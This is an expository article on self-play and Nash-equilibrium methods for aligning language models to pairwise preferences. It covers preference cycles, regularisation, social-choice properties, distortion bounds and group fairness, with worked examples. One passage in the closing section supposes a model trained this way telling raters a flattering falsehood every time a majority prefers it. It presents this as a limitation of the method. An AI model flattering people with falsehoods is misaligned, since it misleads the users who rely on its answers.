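# Convergence and Nash equilibrium in self-play alignment of language models

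## What game is a language model playing when it is trained by self-play?

Self-play alignment is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models. The model and an opponent answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that win. The opponent is usually the model itself or an earlier version of it. The stated goal is usually a Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory that here means a model that no rival beats more than half the time.

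These methods are a reaction to an older recipe, and they make most sense next to it.

### Scores, comparisons and cycles

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and each run draws one answer from that distribution. Fine-tuning changes this distribution, which researchers call the model's policy and write as π(y | x).

Developers collect pairwise preference data to decide in which direction to train the model. Each record contains a prompt, two answers, and which answer a person (or another language model) judged better. The data come in this form because people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one.

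The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these records in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a single answer and outputs a number r(x, y), so that the answers people preferred score higher than the ones they rejected. They then train the language model to produce answers with high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. For any reward function, there is a known formula for the policy that best trades reward against drift, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting policy by an exponential of its reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fitted the policy directly to the comparisons.

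Both methods lean on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that each answer has one score and that score differences fix every preference probability:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Scores sit on a line, and this is where the trouble starts. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward function would then need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible, as Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. Nobody has to be confused for such a preference cycle to arise. Take three raters who rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each ranking is perfectly orderly, yet two raters out of three prefer A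 to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about annotators who are each consistent. (How often real preference data contain cycles is a separate, empirical matter.)

A preference model avoids the problem by taking x and both answers, y and y′, and outputting P(y ≻ y′ | x) directly. Its only constraint is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) and P(y′ ≻ y | x) must sum to one. This doesn't tie the A–B probability to the B–C or C–A probability, so the model can represent a cycle as easily as a ranking. Developers can train such a model on human comparisons or prompt a large language model to choose the better of two answers. However, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) notes that a learnt preference model can capture properties of human preferences only as far as the training data contain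 them.

An example from *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) shows what the score loses. It has a single prompt with three possible answers, a, b and c. The table gives the probability that the row's answer beats the column's.

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| b | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| c | 20% | 90% | 50% |

So b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c. If we fit Bradley–Terry scores to equally many comparisons of each pair, the scores rank the answers by total wins. c ranks first because it wins 55% of its comparisons with the other two answers, against 50% for b and 45% for a. The fitted scores imply that c beats a about 57% of the time, but the true figure is 20%. A language model that maximises the fitted score as its reward always answers c, and a rival that always answers a beats it 80% of the time.

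The top score also depends on how often each pair is compared. If the dataset had twice as many a–c comparisons, with everyone's preferences unchanged, the top score would move from c to a. Munos and colleagues make the general point that a reward model's score for an answer depends on which other answers are in the dataset, whereas an ideal preference model, with unlimited data, would give the same probability for a pair however the developers sampled it.

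### The game

If no single answer is best, "train the model to give the best answer" has no meaning, and the objective needs another form. Self-play methods take it from a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy. Chance draws a prompt x from some distribution ρ, each policy draws an answer, and the judge compares the two. The first player's payoff is the win rate of its policy π against the opponent's policy π′:

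P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′ | x) over x from ρ, y from π(· | x) and y′ from π′(· | x)

The opponent's payoff is P(π′ ≻ π) = 1 − P(π ≻ π′), so the two payoffs always sum to one and whatever one player gains the other loses. (Some papers put wins and losses on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes the game zero-sum and changes nothing else.)

Each move in this game is a whole answer, both players move at once, and the judge's preferences alone determine who wins. Unlike chess or Go, the game has no board and no sequence of turns.

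A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because both players face the same game, there is always an equilibrium in which they use the same policy, π⋆. Written out, for every rival policy π:

P(π ≻ π⋆) ≤ P(π⋆ ≻ π⋆) ≤ P(π⋆ ≻ π)

The middle term is exactly one half because a policy playing a copy of itself is as likely to draw y against y′ as y′ against y, and the two win probabilities sum to one. The right-hand inequality therefore means that π⋆ wins at least half the time against any other policy, which makes the equilibrium attractive.

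Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy has a win rate of at least 1/2 against every opponent. The theorem guarantees that a game of this kind has a value v. One player has a policy that secures a win rate of at least v whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a policy that holds that player to at most v, and so secures at least 1 − v for itself. Because the players' roles are interchangeable, both can secure the same win rate, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2.

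The property also holds on each prompt separately, provided that a policy's behaviour on one prompt does not constrain its behaviour on another. Suppose π⋆ lost to some rival on one prompt. A second rival could copy π⋆ on every other prompt, scoring one half there, and answer this prompt as the first rival does. It would then beat π⋆ overall, which contradicts the equilibrium. Real networks share parameters across prompts, so they may not satisfy this condition.

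*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), another survey, uses the property to define alignment. Under this definition, a policy is aligned if no other policy dominates it under the judge's preferences, and there is no hidden utility function to maximise. Whether the definition is a good one depends on what winning under a given judge implies about the answers.

When one answer beats every other in head-to-head majority comparison, it is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy gives that answer every time. The game therefore has the same solution as ordinary reward maximisation wherever a reward function fits the preferences. The solutions differ when the preferences form a cycle. As *Back to Blackwell* (2026) notes, every answer may then lose to some other answer, and only a policy that randomises can avoid losing on average to any of them.

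Most policies fall short of equilibrium, and exploitability measures by how much:

exploitability(π) = 1/2 − the lowest value of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′

Exploitability is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls the same quantity "suboptimality". In the three-answer game, the policy that always answers c has a worst-case win rate of 20%, which occurs against a, so its exploitability is 0.3. The worst rival for the policy that gives each answer a third of the time is the one that always answers c. Against that rival it wins (80 + 10 + 50) / 3 ≈ 46.7% of the time, so its exploitability is about 0.033.

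### Solving the three-answer game

Getting from 0.033 to zero takes only school algebra. Let p(a), p(b) and p(c) be the probabilities that the equilibrium policy gives to the three answers. The policy must score at least one half against each answer and exactly one half against itself. Its score against itself is the average of its scores against a, b and c, weighted by these probabilities. If all three probabilities are positive, a score above one half against any answer would pull the average above one half, so all three scores must be exactly one half.

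It is convenient to work with margins, meaning how far a win probability lies above 50%. The margin of b over a is 0.4, of c over b 0.4, and of a over c 0.3. The three conditions become:

- against a: 0.4 p(b) − 0.3 p(c) = 0
- against b: 0.4 p(c) − 0.4 p(a) = 0
- against c: 0.3 p(a) − 0.4 p(b) = 0

The middle line gives p(a) = p(c), and the last gives p(b) = ¾ p(a). The weights are therefore in the ratio 4 : 3 : 4, and since they sum to one, the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), or roughly 36%, 27% and 36%. Liu and colleagues give the same point as the game's unique equilibrium. As a check, the equilibrium strategy's win rate against a rival that always answers a is (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) / 11 = 5.5 / 11 = 1/2.

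In any three-answer cycle, each answer's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Here b gets the smallest weight because a's margin over c is the smallest of the three, even though b wins more of its comparisons with the other two answers than a does. The weights balance the rivals' margins against one another so that no counter-strategy gains an advantage, rather than rewarding answers for winning often. If a beat c 90% of the time instead of 80%, all three margins would be equal and so would all three weights.

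### Staying near the starting model

In practice nobody lets a language model roam over all possible policies. A judge is most reliable on answers like the ones in its training data, and a model that moves far from its starting point can lose abilities that the judge never checks. Most methods therefore add a penalty for distance from a reference policy μ, usually the model from which training begins. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, which for one prompt is:

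KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / μ(y) ), summed over all answers y

The KL divergence of π from μ is zero when the two distributions are equal, positive otherwise, and infinite if π gives positive probability to an answer that μ never produces. If μ gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each, the KL divergence from μ is about 0.009 for the equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) and log 3, or about 1.1, for the policy that always answers c.

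Munos and colleagues build the penalty into the game itself. Both players pay τ times their own divergence from μ:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

These payoffs still sum to one, so the symmetry argument applies here too. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, called the regularised equilibrium of strength τ. When τ is zero, the game is the original one, and as τ grows, the equilibrium moves towards μ.

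The 50% property does not survive the change intact, a point that Liu and colleagues press against earlier methods. Write π⋆_τ for the regularised equilibrium. Putting it into the definition and rearranging gives:

P(π⋆_τ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − τ [ KL(π, μ) − KL(π⋆_τ, μ) ]

A rival policy can therefore beat π⋆_τ more than half the time, but only by moving further from the reference policy than π⋆_τ does, and its win rate exceeds one half by at most τ times the extra distance. This weaker guarantee may be acceptable when τ is small, but it is not the original one, and papers that refer to "the Nash equilibrium" do not always specify whether it is the regularized or the original equilibrium.

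### Who the opponent is

The equilibrium is a target, and a training run needs someone to play against on the way there. The simplest choice is the current model. Swamy and colleagues sample several answers from one model, have the judge compare them in pairs, and reward each answer with the share of comparisons that it wins. An idealised version of one update fits in a line:

new π(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) )

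Here P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from the current policy, and the step size η sets how far one update moves the policy. If the three-answer game starts with each answer at a third and η = 1, one update changes the shares of a, b and c to 32.2%, 33.3% and 34.5%. Answer c gains because it wins most often against an even mix. Answer a loses share, even though its equilibrium share is more than a third.

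Playing against a past self means freezing an earlier checkpoint and training the current model to beat it. A run can also play against a mixture of past selves by keeping every checkpoint and drawing the opponent from them at random. For large models, this takes a lot of memory and compute because each checkpoint has to be stored and generate answers. Munos and colleagues try to approximate the mixture with a single network whose parameters are a running average of past parameters, which takes less of both.

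Their main method uses yet another opponent, a blend of the current model with the starting model. It multiplies the two models' probabilities after raising them to powers that sum to one:

π′(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) · μ(y)^β

The opponent is the current model when β = 0 and the starting model μ, which never changes, when β = 1. Values in between move the opponent from the current model toward μ. For example, if the current model's probabilities are (80%, 10%, 10%) and μ is uniform, β = 0.25 gives an opponent of about (70%, 15%, 15%).

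Finally, the opponent can be a second model with its own parameters that also trains to win. This is the most literal version of a two-player game, but it doubles the memory and tends to be unstable when the players are neural networks. Swamy and colleagues prove that the second model is unnecessary for finding the equilibrium. If two identical learners start from the same policy and play each other, they receive the same feedback because the game is symmetric, so they make the same updates and stay identical in every round. A single model playing itself therefore goes through the same sequence of policies.

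### Where the idea came from

This game draws on two older lines of work, one on computing an equilibrium and one on choosing fairly when majorities disagree.

This line of computational work began at the RAND Corporation, where Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, described processes that settle at the solution of a game, including processes for symmetric games like the one above. In 1951 Brown published the best known of them as "fictitious play", in which each player looks at the opponent's whole record and picks the single move that does best against it. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the procedure converges to the value of any finite zero-sum game. The result does not extend to all finite games, since Shapley later found a non-zero-sum game with three moves per player in which the move frequencies never settle. Berger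 (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, adds that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas modern textbooks have them update simultaneously, though Robinson's proof covers both versions.

Robinson's theorem is about the record, and the latest choice may behave quite differently. If one player runs fictitious play against its own record in the three-answer game, starting from a, it chooses a, b, b, c, c, c, c, c, a, and so on. The choices never settle, but their overall shares approach 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. This is called average-iterate convergence, in which the mixture of all past policies approaches the equilibrium but the current policy need not. Last-iterate convergence means that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium. The average is often enough for a game theorist, but last-iterate convergence is more practical for deploying a language model, since using the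 average means storing and running many models.

The other line of work comes from voting theory. Kreweras in 1965, and Fishburn independently in 1984, proposed resolving majority cycles by choosing the winner by lottery, with the odds set so that no other lottery over the candidates would beat it in expected majority margin. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces this history and notes that these "maximal lotteries" are exactly the equilibrium strategies of the game whose payoffs are the majority margins. Economists and mathematicians have since rediscovered them several times.

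Machine learning researchers reached the same concept through work on web search. A search engine can learn which of two rankings a user prefers much more reliably than it can learn how good either ranking is. In 2009, Yue and colleagues used this idea to define the dueling-bandits problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most early work assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues dropped that assumption and looked for a randomised policy that beats or ties every other, which they named the von Neumann winner. They also let the best action depend on context, such as the user or the query, just as a language model's best response depends on the prompt. One of their algorithms plays two copies of a learner against each other.

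Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023, calling it Nash learning from human feedback, and tested it on text summarisation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, describes the method in two steps that mirror RLHF, first fitting a preference model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and then searching for the equilibrium of the resulting game. In January 2024, Swamy and colleagues followed with Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which relies on the single-player argument above. They call the target a minimax winner, and their guarantee is for the average iterate. They ran their experiments on continuous control tasks, not on language models.

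## What would reaching the equilibrium guarantee about a model's answers?

We assume for now that a training run ends exactly at the equilibrium of the original game, with no penalty for distance from the starting model, and that the judge predicts people's preferences without error. No real run meets either condition, but assuming both lets us consider whether the equilibrium is worth reaching separately from how hard it is to reach.

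### When one answer beats all the others

If a Condorcet winner exists, a model at equilibrium gives that answer on every run. A rival that always gives the Condorcet winner ties with the model when their answers match and wins more than half the time when they differ. A model that ever gives another answer therefore loses to this rival overall, so it cannot be at equilibrium.

When there are only two possible answers, a model at equilibrium always gives the one most people prefer, however small the majority. If the split is 51% to 49%, the 49% never see the answer they wanted.

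In social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, a rule is Condorcet consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. RLHF is not Condorcet consistent. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers A-B-C and the other 49% rank them B-C-A. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so the equilibrium is to answer A every time. But B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C. If each pair is compared equally often, B has the most wins in total and gets the highest fitted Bradley–Terry score. A policy that maximises this reward therefore answers B every time.

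In this example, the equilibrium's choice, A, is not obviously better than B. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 49% of people rank A last. Condorcet consistency means following the majority in each pairwise comparison, so anyone who objects to the result here also has reason to object to the equilibrium.

### When no answer does

Without a Condorcet winner the model has to randomise. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that the equilibrium mixes several answers if and only if no Condorcet winner exists, and that the mix then contains at least three answers, barring exact ties. Two cannot be enough. Every answer in the mix has to score exactly one half against the mix, and the stronger of two answers would score more. A fully optimised reward maximiser, by contrast, settles on a single answer whether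 or not a Condorcet winner exists. (How often real preferences lack one is the next section's subject.)

In the three-answer game, no answer or mix of answers beats the mix of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11 more than half the time. This guarantee covers the mix as a whole, but someone who asks once reads only one answer, and each of the three answers loses to one of the others 80% or 90% of the time.

The guarantee therefore depends on the decoding settings too. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, gives the same answer to the same prompt each time. In this game it would raise the exploitability from zero to 0.3 or 0.4, depending on which answer it gave. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely, also raises exploitability, but by less. A temperature of one half, applied to whole answers, squares the three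 probabilities and rescales them, so the mix becomes about 39%, 22% and 39%. A rival that always answers a then wins 53% of the time. In both cases the developer has deployed a different policy from the one that training produced, even though the training itself worked.

### Three types of annotator

Munos and colleagues argue that this spreading is desirable. In their example, three types of annotator compare three answers. Each type has a firm preference in one pair and chooses 50/50 at random in the other two.

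| Type | Share of annotators | Always prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | y₂ to y₁ |
| 2 | 34% | y₁ to y₃ |
| 3 | 34% | y₃ to y₂ |

(Munos and colleagues keep the shares general: type 1 has a share of 1/3 − ε and the other two have 1/3 + ε/2 each.)

Across the whole population, y₂ beats y₁ 66% of the time, because all of type 1 and half of everyone else choose it. Similarly, y₁ beats y₃ 67% of the time and y₃ beats y₂ 67% of the time, so the preferences form a cycle. The average win rates against the other two answers are 50.5% for y₁, 49.5% for y₂ and 50% for y₃. A reward model gives y₁ the highest score because of this small lead, so the reward maximiser always answers y₁.

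At equilibrium, each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 16, 17 and 17 points, so the weights are 34% for y₁, 34% for y₂ and 32% for y₃. If type 1 grows to 34% and the other two types shrink to 33% each, the reward maximiser switches from always answering y₁ to always answering y₂. The equilibrium weights move to 33%, 33% and 34%, a change too small to notice.

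Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of the annotators better and is less sensitive to who is in the pool. It is less sensitive in this example, but its smoothness depends on the cycle. With two answers and no cycle, the equilibrium flips from one to the other as the majority crosses 50%, just as the reward maximiser does.

An equilibrium that spreads over three answers also doesn't necessarily represent each group in proportion to its size. If type 1 makes up 24% of annotators and the other two types make up 38% each, the equilibrium is 38% y₁, 38% y₂ and 24% y₃. The answer type 1 chooses most often, y₂, gets 38% even though type 1 is the smallest group. Type 3's favourite, y₃, gets only 24%, although type 3 makes up 38% of annotators. The equilibrium weights are set so that no rival can gain, and they match the group sizes only when the groups are equal.

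### Which answers appear, and how often

The equilibrium still limits which answers can appear. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers such that every member beats every answer outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that answer. In the three-answer game, it contains all three answers. A rule is Smith consistent if it only gives answers from the Smith set.

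The equilibrium has this property because any policy that sometimes answers from outside the set loses to a rival that copies its behaviour inside the set and never answers from outside. The two tie when both answers come from inside the set, and the rival wins more than half the time when the policy's answer comes from outside. For example, if the three-answer game gains a fourth answer that loses to each of the others by 51 to 49, the equilibrium never gives that answer.

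Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much of this depends on using the win probability itself as the payoff. They let the payoff be Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ. Taking Ψ(t) = t gives the usual game, and taking the log-odds, Ψ(t) = log(t / (1 − t)), gives back the RLHF objective when the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model. Assuming no ties, and a Ψ that is continuous at one half, they find necessary and sufficient conditions:

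| Property of the equilibrium | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistent | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| Condorcet consistent, and mixed whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |
| Smith consistent | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2 |

The condition in the top row is weak. Ψ need not be increasing, as long as it keeps wins and losses on the correct sides of a tie. The equality in the bottom row means that a win raises the payoff above that of a tie by exactly as much as the matching loss lowers it. If wins raise the payoff by more than losses lower it, the model still randomises when it should, but it may give answers from outside the Smith set.

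So the equilibrium's choice of answers is robust, but their proportions depend on the payoff. In the three-answer game, the usual payoff gives 36%, 27% and 36%. The log-odds payoff gives 38%, 24% and 38%. A payoff of plus one for any majority and minus one for any minority gives a third each. All three payoffs are Smith consistent, and the preferences themselves give no reason to favor one set of proportions over another.

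In 2024, Xiao and colleagues proposed a standard for making the proportions meaningful, which they call preference matching. When preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model with scores r, the language model should give each answer y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If one of two answers is preferred 51% of the time, the model should give that answer 51% of the time and the other 49%. Bradley–Terry preferences without ties always have a Condorcet winner, so any Condorcet-consistent payoff makes the model always give that one answer, which fails the standard. Shi and colleagues prove that abandoning Condorcet consistency doesn't help either.

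Their theorem shows that no payoff of a particular form has the target as its unique equilibrium for every possible target. In this form, an answer earns a fixed constant against itself. An answer with target probability p earns f(p/q) against a different answer with target probability q, where f is a smooth function that depends on neither the target nor the number of possible answers. The restriction is reasonable because, under Bradley–Terry, comparing two answers reveals only the ratio of their target probabilities.

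The proof starts from the fact that, at a unique equilibrium where every answer has positive probability, the policy must score the same against every answer the opponent could give. Shi and colleagues then shift a little target probability from one answer to another and require the scores to stay equal. Only a constant payoff meets this requirement for every number of answers, but with a constant payoff every policy is an equilibrium, so the equilibrium is not unique.

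A payoff that depends on the number of possible answers can get around the theorem, but this is awkward for a language model because the number is unknown and extremely large. The theorem also doesn't cover games with a KL penalty, and Xiao and colleagues achieved matching in RLHF by changing its objective.

However, an ordinary penalty is a poor substitute. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that when the penalty is weak, a small gap in reward can shift probability a lot. With the 51–49 split and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, RLHF reproduces 51–49 exactly at penalty strength τ = 1, but gives the majority's answer 98% of the time at τ = 0.01. The regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.01 gives it 73% of the time. The minority's answer still appears, but its share depends on the penalty and the starting model as well as on how many people want it.

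### Average utility

Counting wins leaves out how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what this omission can cost. They suppose that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and that users compare answers noisily. A user prefers y to y′ with probability

σ( κ · (u(y) − u(y′)) )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and κ sets how reliably choices follow utilities (the paper writes β). If users pick their worst answer over their best 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6. Each person fits a Bradley–Terry model of their own here, while the population as a whole need not fit one.

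The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method does achieve, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of what was available. The results revolve around one expression:

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

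This is close to 1 when κ is small and close to κ/2 when κ is large. At κ = 4.6 it is about 2.34.

| Method | No limit on distance from the starting model | Policy must stay within a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(κ) | D(κ) |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about κ for large κ, at most D(κ)² | can grow exponentially in κ |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D(κ) | at least D(κ) |

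Nash learning thus has the best worst case that any method could have with this kind of data. The proof is short and uses the 50% property directly. The equilibrium wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve by straight lines, which turns a statement about win rates into one about average utilities. If x and y are two answers and U is average utility, then

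P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ κ · ( L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y) ), with L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(κ) − 1/2) / κ

When x is the equilibrium and y is the best policy, the left side is at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ = D(κ) times the equilibrium's.

The matching lower bound comes from a population with a minority that strongly prefers one answer. Let κ be 4.6, and suppose about 19% of users have utility 1 for this special answer and 0 for every other answer. The remaining 81% have utility 0 for the special answer and 0.1 for each of the others. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but every comparison comes out 50–50, so no method can tell from the data which answer is special. If the minority shrinks to 18%, the special answer narrowly loses every comparison, and the equilibrium never gives it, even though its average utility is still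 more than twice that of any other answer.

RLHF's exponential failure has a different cause. Gölz and colleagues build a case in which nearly all comparisons involve one popular answer that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well and the rest badly. The KL limit keeps the policy away from the popular answer, so the outcome depends on the two answers with the least accurate scores, and RLHF favors the wrong one. If the developers also sample the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way, no bound in terms of κ exists.

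A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, 2026), gives a more favourable result for RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards before the policy trains on them. The paper focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those of the starting model. When both answers in every comparison come independently from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF with clipping grows only in proportion to κ, so the gap with Nash learning is no longer exponential. Nash learning still has the better constant and needs no such condition on the data.

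All these bounds apply to a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, and they assume that κ is the same for everybody. The guarantee weakens as people more reliably choose what they like, and it disappears if nobody ever errs. This is because the noise in their choices carries the information about strength of feeling, since people waver between answers they like about equally but not between one they love and one they hate. The bounds also concern an average, which Gölz and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population.

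### Groups inside the population

A good average across all users does not guarantee a good result for any particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) starts from this problem. If there are two equally common types of user and two answers, and each type has utility 1 for its own answer and 0 for the other, any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of one half, while a policy that is given the user's type can achieve 1. Chat services often have some information about the user from custom instructions, settings and stored memory.

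Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), takes a list of possibly overlapping groups that the developer fixes in advance. It maintains one policy per group, answers each user with a blend of the policies for that user's groups, and updates those policies after each comparison. The final model averages the blends from all rounds. Within each listed group, no fixed policy can beat the final model by more than a small error, which shrinks as comparisons from that group accumulate. Under the same assumptions about utilities, the bound D(κ) holds for each group, measured against that group's own best policy. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

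Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility on held-out ratings. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning, compared with 1.12 under an untrained policy that served the four coffees at random. Learning a single policy for everyone raised the population's average utility but lowered that of several groups.

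In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under sixteen personas. The figures were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the random policy. These main results use comparisons that always follow the ratings, a setting where the theory gives no guarantee. With noisy comparisons at κ = 4, the coffee figures were 1.09 and 1.27. In both experiments the policy chooses among a few fixed options, and neither experiment trains a language model on the comparisons.

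GLHF needs to know which groups a user belongs to. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proposes population-proportional alignment as a standard for fair treatment without group labels. If a share w of people have a given answer as their favourite, the model should give that answer with probability at least α · w, for some positive α that may depend on the population. Nash learning and RLHF both fail this standard for every α, because they can give zero probability to an answer that is the favourite of 49% of people.

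Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer meets the standard perfectly. But pairwise data don't determine how many people have each favourite. If half the population ranks A-B-C and half ranks C-B-A, every pair splits 50–50 and nobody has B as a favourite. If all six possible rankings are equally common, every pair still splits 50–50, but a third of people have B as their favourite.

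Kim and colleagues instead use an upper bound on the share of people whose favourite is a given answer y. Those people choose y in every comparison, so their share can't exceed y's lowest win rate against any other answer. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to its lowest win rate. With two answers, the probabilities equal the shares, so a 51–49 split gives 51% and 49%.

They also prove that no rule can be both Condorcet consistent and proportional in this sense, so a developer has to choose. Suppose 49% of people rank the answers A-B-C, 49% rank them C-B-A, and the remaining 2% put B first and split evenly between A and C. B beats each of the others by 51 to 49, so the equilibrium always gives B. Exact proportionality would give B 2% of the time, and Kim and colleagues' method gives it about 34% of the time. The equilibrium serves nearly everyone well if B is a decent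 compromise, but proportionality looks better if B is a bland answer that satisfies neither side. The proportionality standard can't distinguish these cases because it counts only first choices, a limitation that Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiments measured how much win rate the proportional method gives up for a higher α. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, Nash learning won 77% of comparisons against a policy that recommends films at random, with an α of zero. The proportional method won 60%, with an α of 0.49, and a tuning parameter moves it smoothly between proportionality and a high win rate. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared their method with DPO. On invented questions about favourite colours, the win rate fell from 86% with DPO to 62% with the proportional method, while α rose from zero to only 0.09. On real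 instructions, the win rate fell by less than one point, while α rose from 0.13 to 0.14 when the groups wanted different levels of expertise and from 0.38 to 0.50 when they wanted different styles. Kim and colleagues did not train a language model by Nash learning, so the comparison most relevant here, between Nash learning and the proportional method, is available only for films.

Kim and colleagues note another defect: the equilibrium violates monotonicity, meaning that an answer can become more popular yet appear less often. In the three-answer game, if a beats c 90% of the time instead of 80%, with everything else unchanged, the equilibrium share of a falls from 36% to 33%. This is because the stronger a is against c, the more of b the policy needs as protection against a rival that always answers a.

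### The equilibrium as an alignment target

At equilibrium, the model's answers would win at least as often as they lose against any other answers the game allows, under this judge. This guarantee is relative, so if all the available answers are bad, the model's answers will be bad too. The equilibrium also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another, as in the case of the 18% minority. The distortion bound limits the resulting loss but doesn't eliminate it.

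Truth and safety enter only through the judge. If 51% of raters prefer a flattering falsehood to a correct answer, the model tells the falsehood every time. RLHF would do the same, so this is no argument for going back, but the equilibrium adds no protection. On factual questions randomising can make things worse. Suppose raters' preferences over three incompatible factual claims form a cycle. The equilibrium gives each of them some of the time, and at least two of the three are false. Liu, Long and colleagues value mixed answers chiefly for prompts that ask for opinions, where the case for them is much stronger. (What happens when the judge misreports the preferences is a separate problem, which comes later.)

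The equilibrium can be defended as a target because it assumes little. Adding up rewards requires a common scale on which one person's strong preference can outweigh another's weak one, and comparisons don't supply that scale. The equilibrium requires only the probability that one answer beats another, and it exists even if those probabilities don't fit a ranking or individual people are inconsistent. Gölz and colleagues' bound assumes utilities that can be averaged across people, but only to evaluate the result. Training doesn't use these utilities, yet it still achieves the best worst-case average utility that one comparison per user allows.

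Unlike the equilibrium, GLHF needs a list of groups and each user's memberships, and the proportional method's guarantees assume that every person has a complete and strict ranking of the answers. A developer who has that information or accepts that assumption can use these methods to protect minorities better than the equilibrium does. A developer who has only unlabelled comparisons from people who disagree has a good reason to aim for the equilibrium, provided the judge already rewards the other qualities the answers need.

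## How often do real preferences form cycles?

The equilibrium has much less distinctive appeal when preferences contain no cycle. Barring ties, it is then a single best answer for each prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that a reward function can rank every pair of answers as the majority does if and only if there is no cycle. RLHF could still miss the best answer, as in the earlier example where 51% of people put A first and the fitted Bradley–Terry scores favoured B. But that error comes from how the scores are fitted, and a developer might fix it while still using scores.

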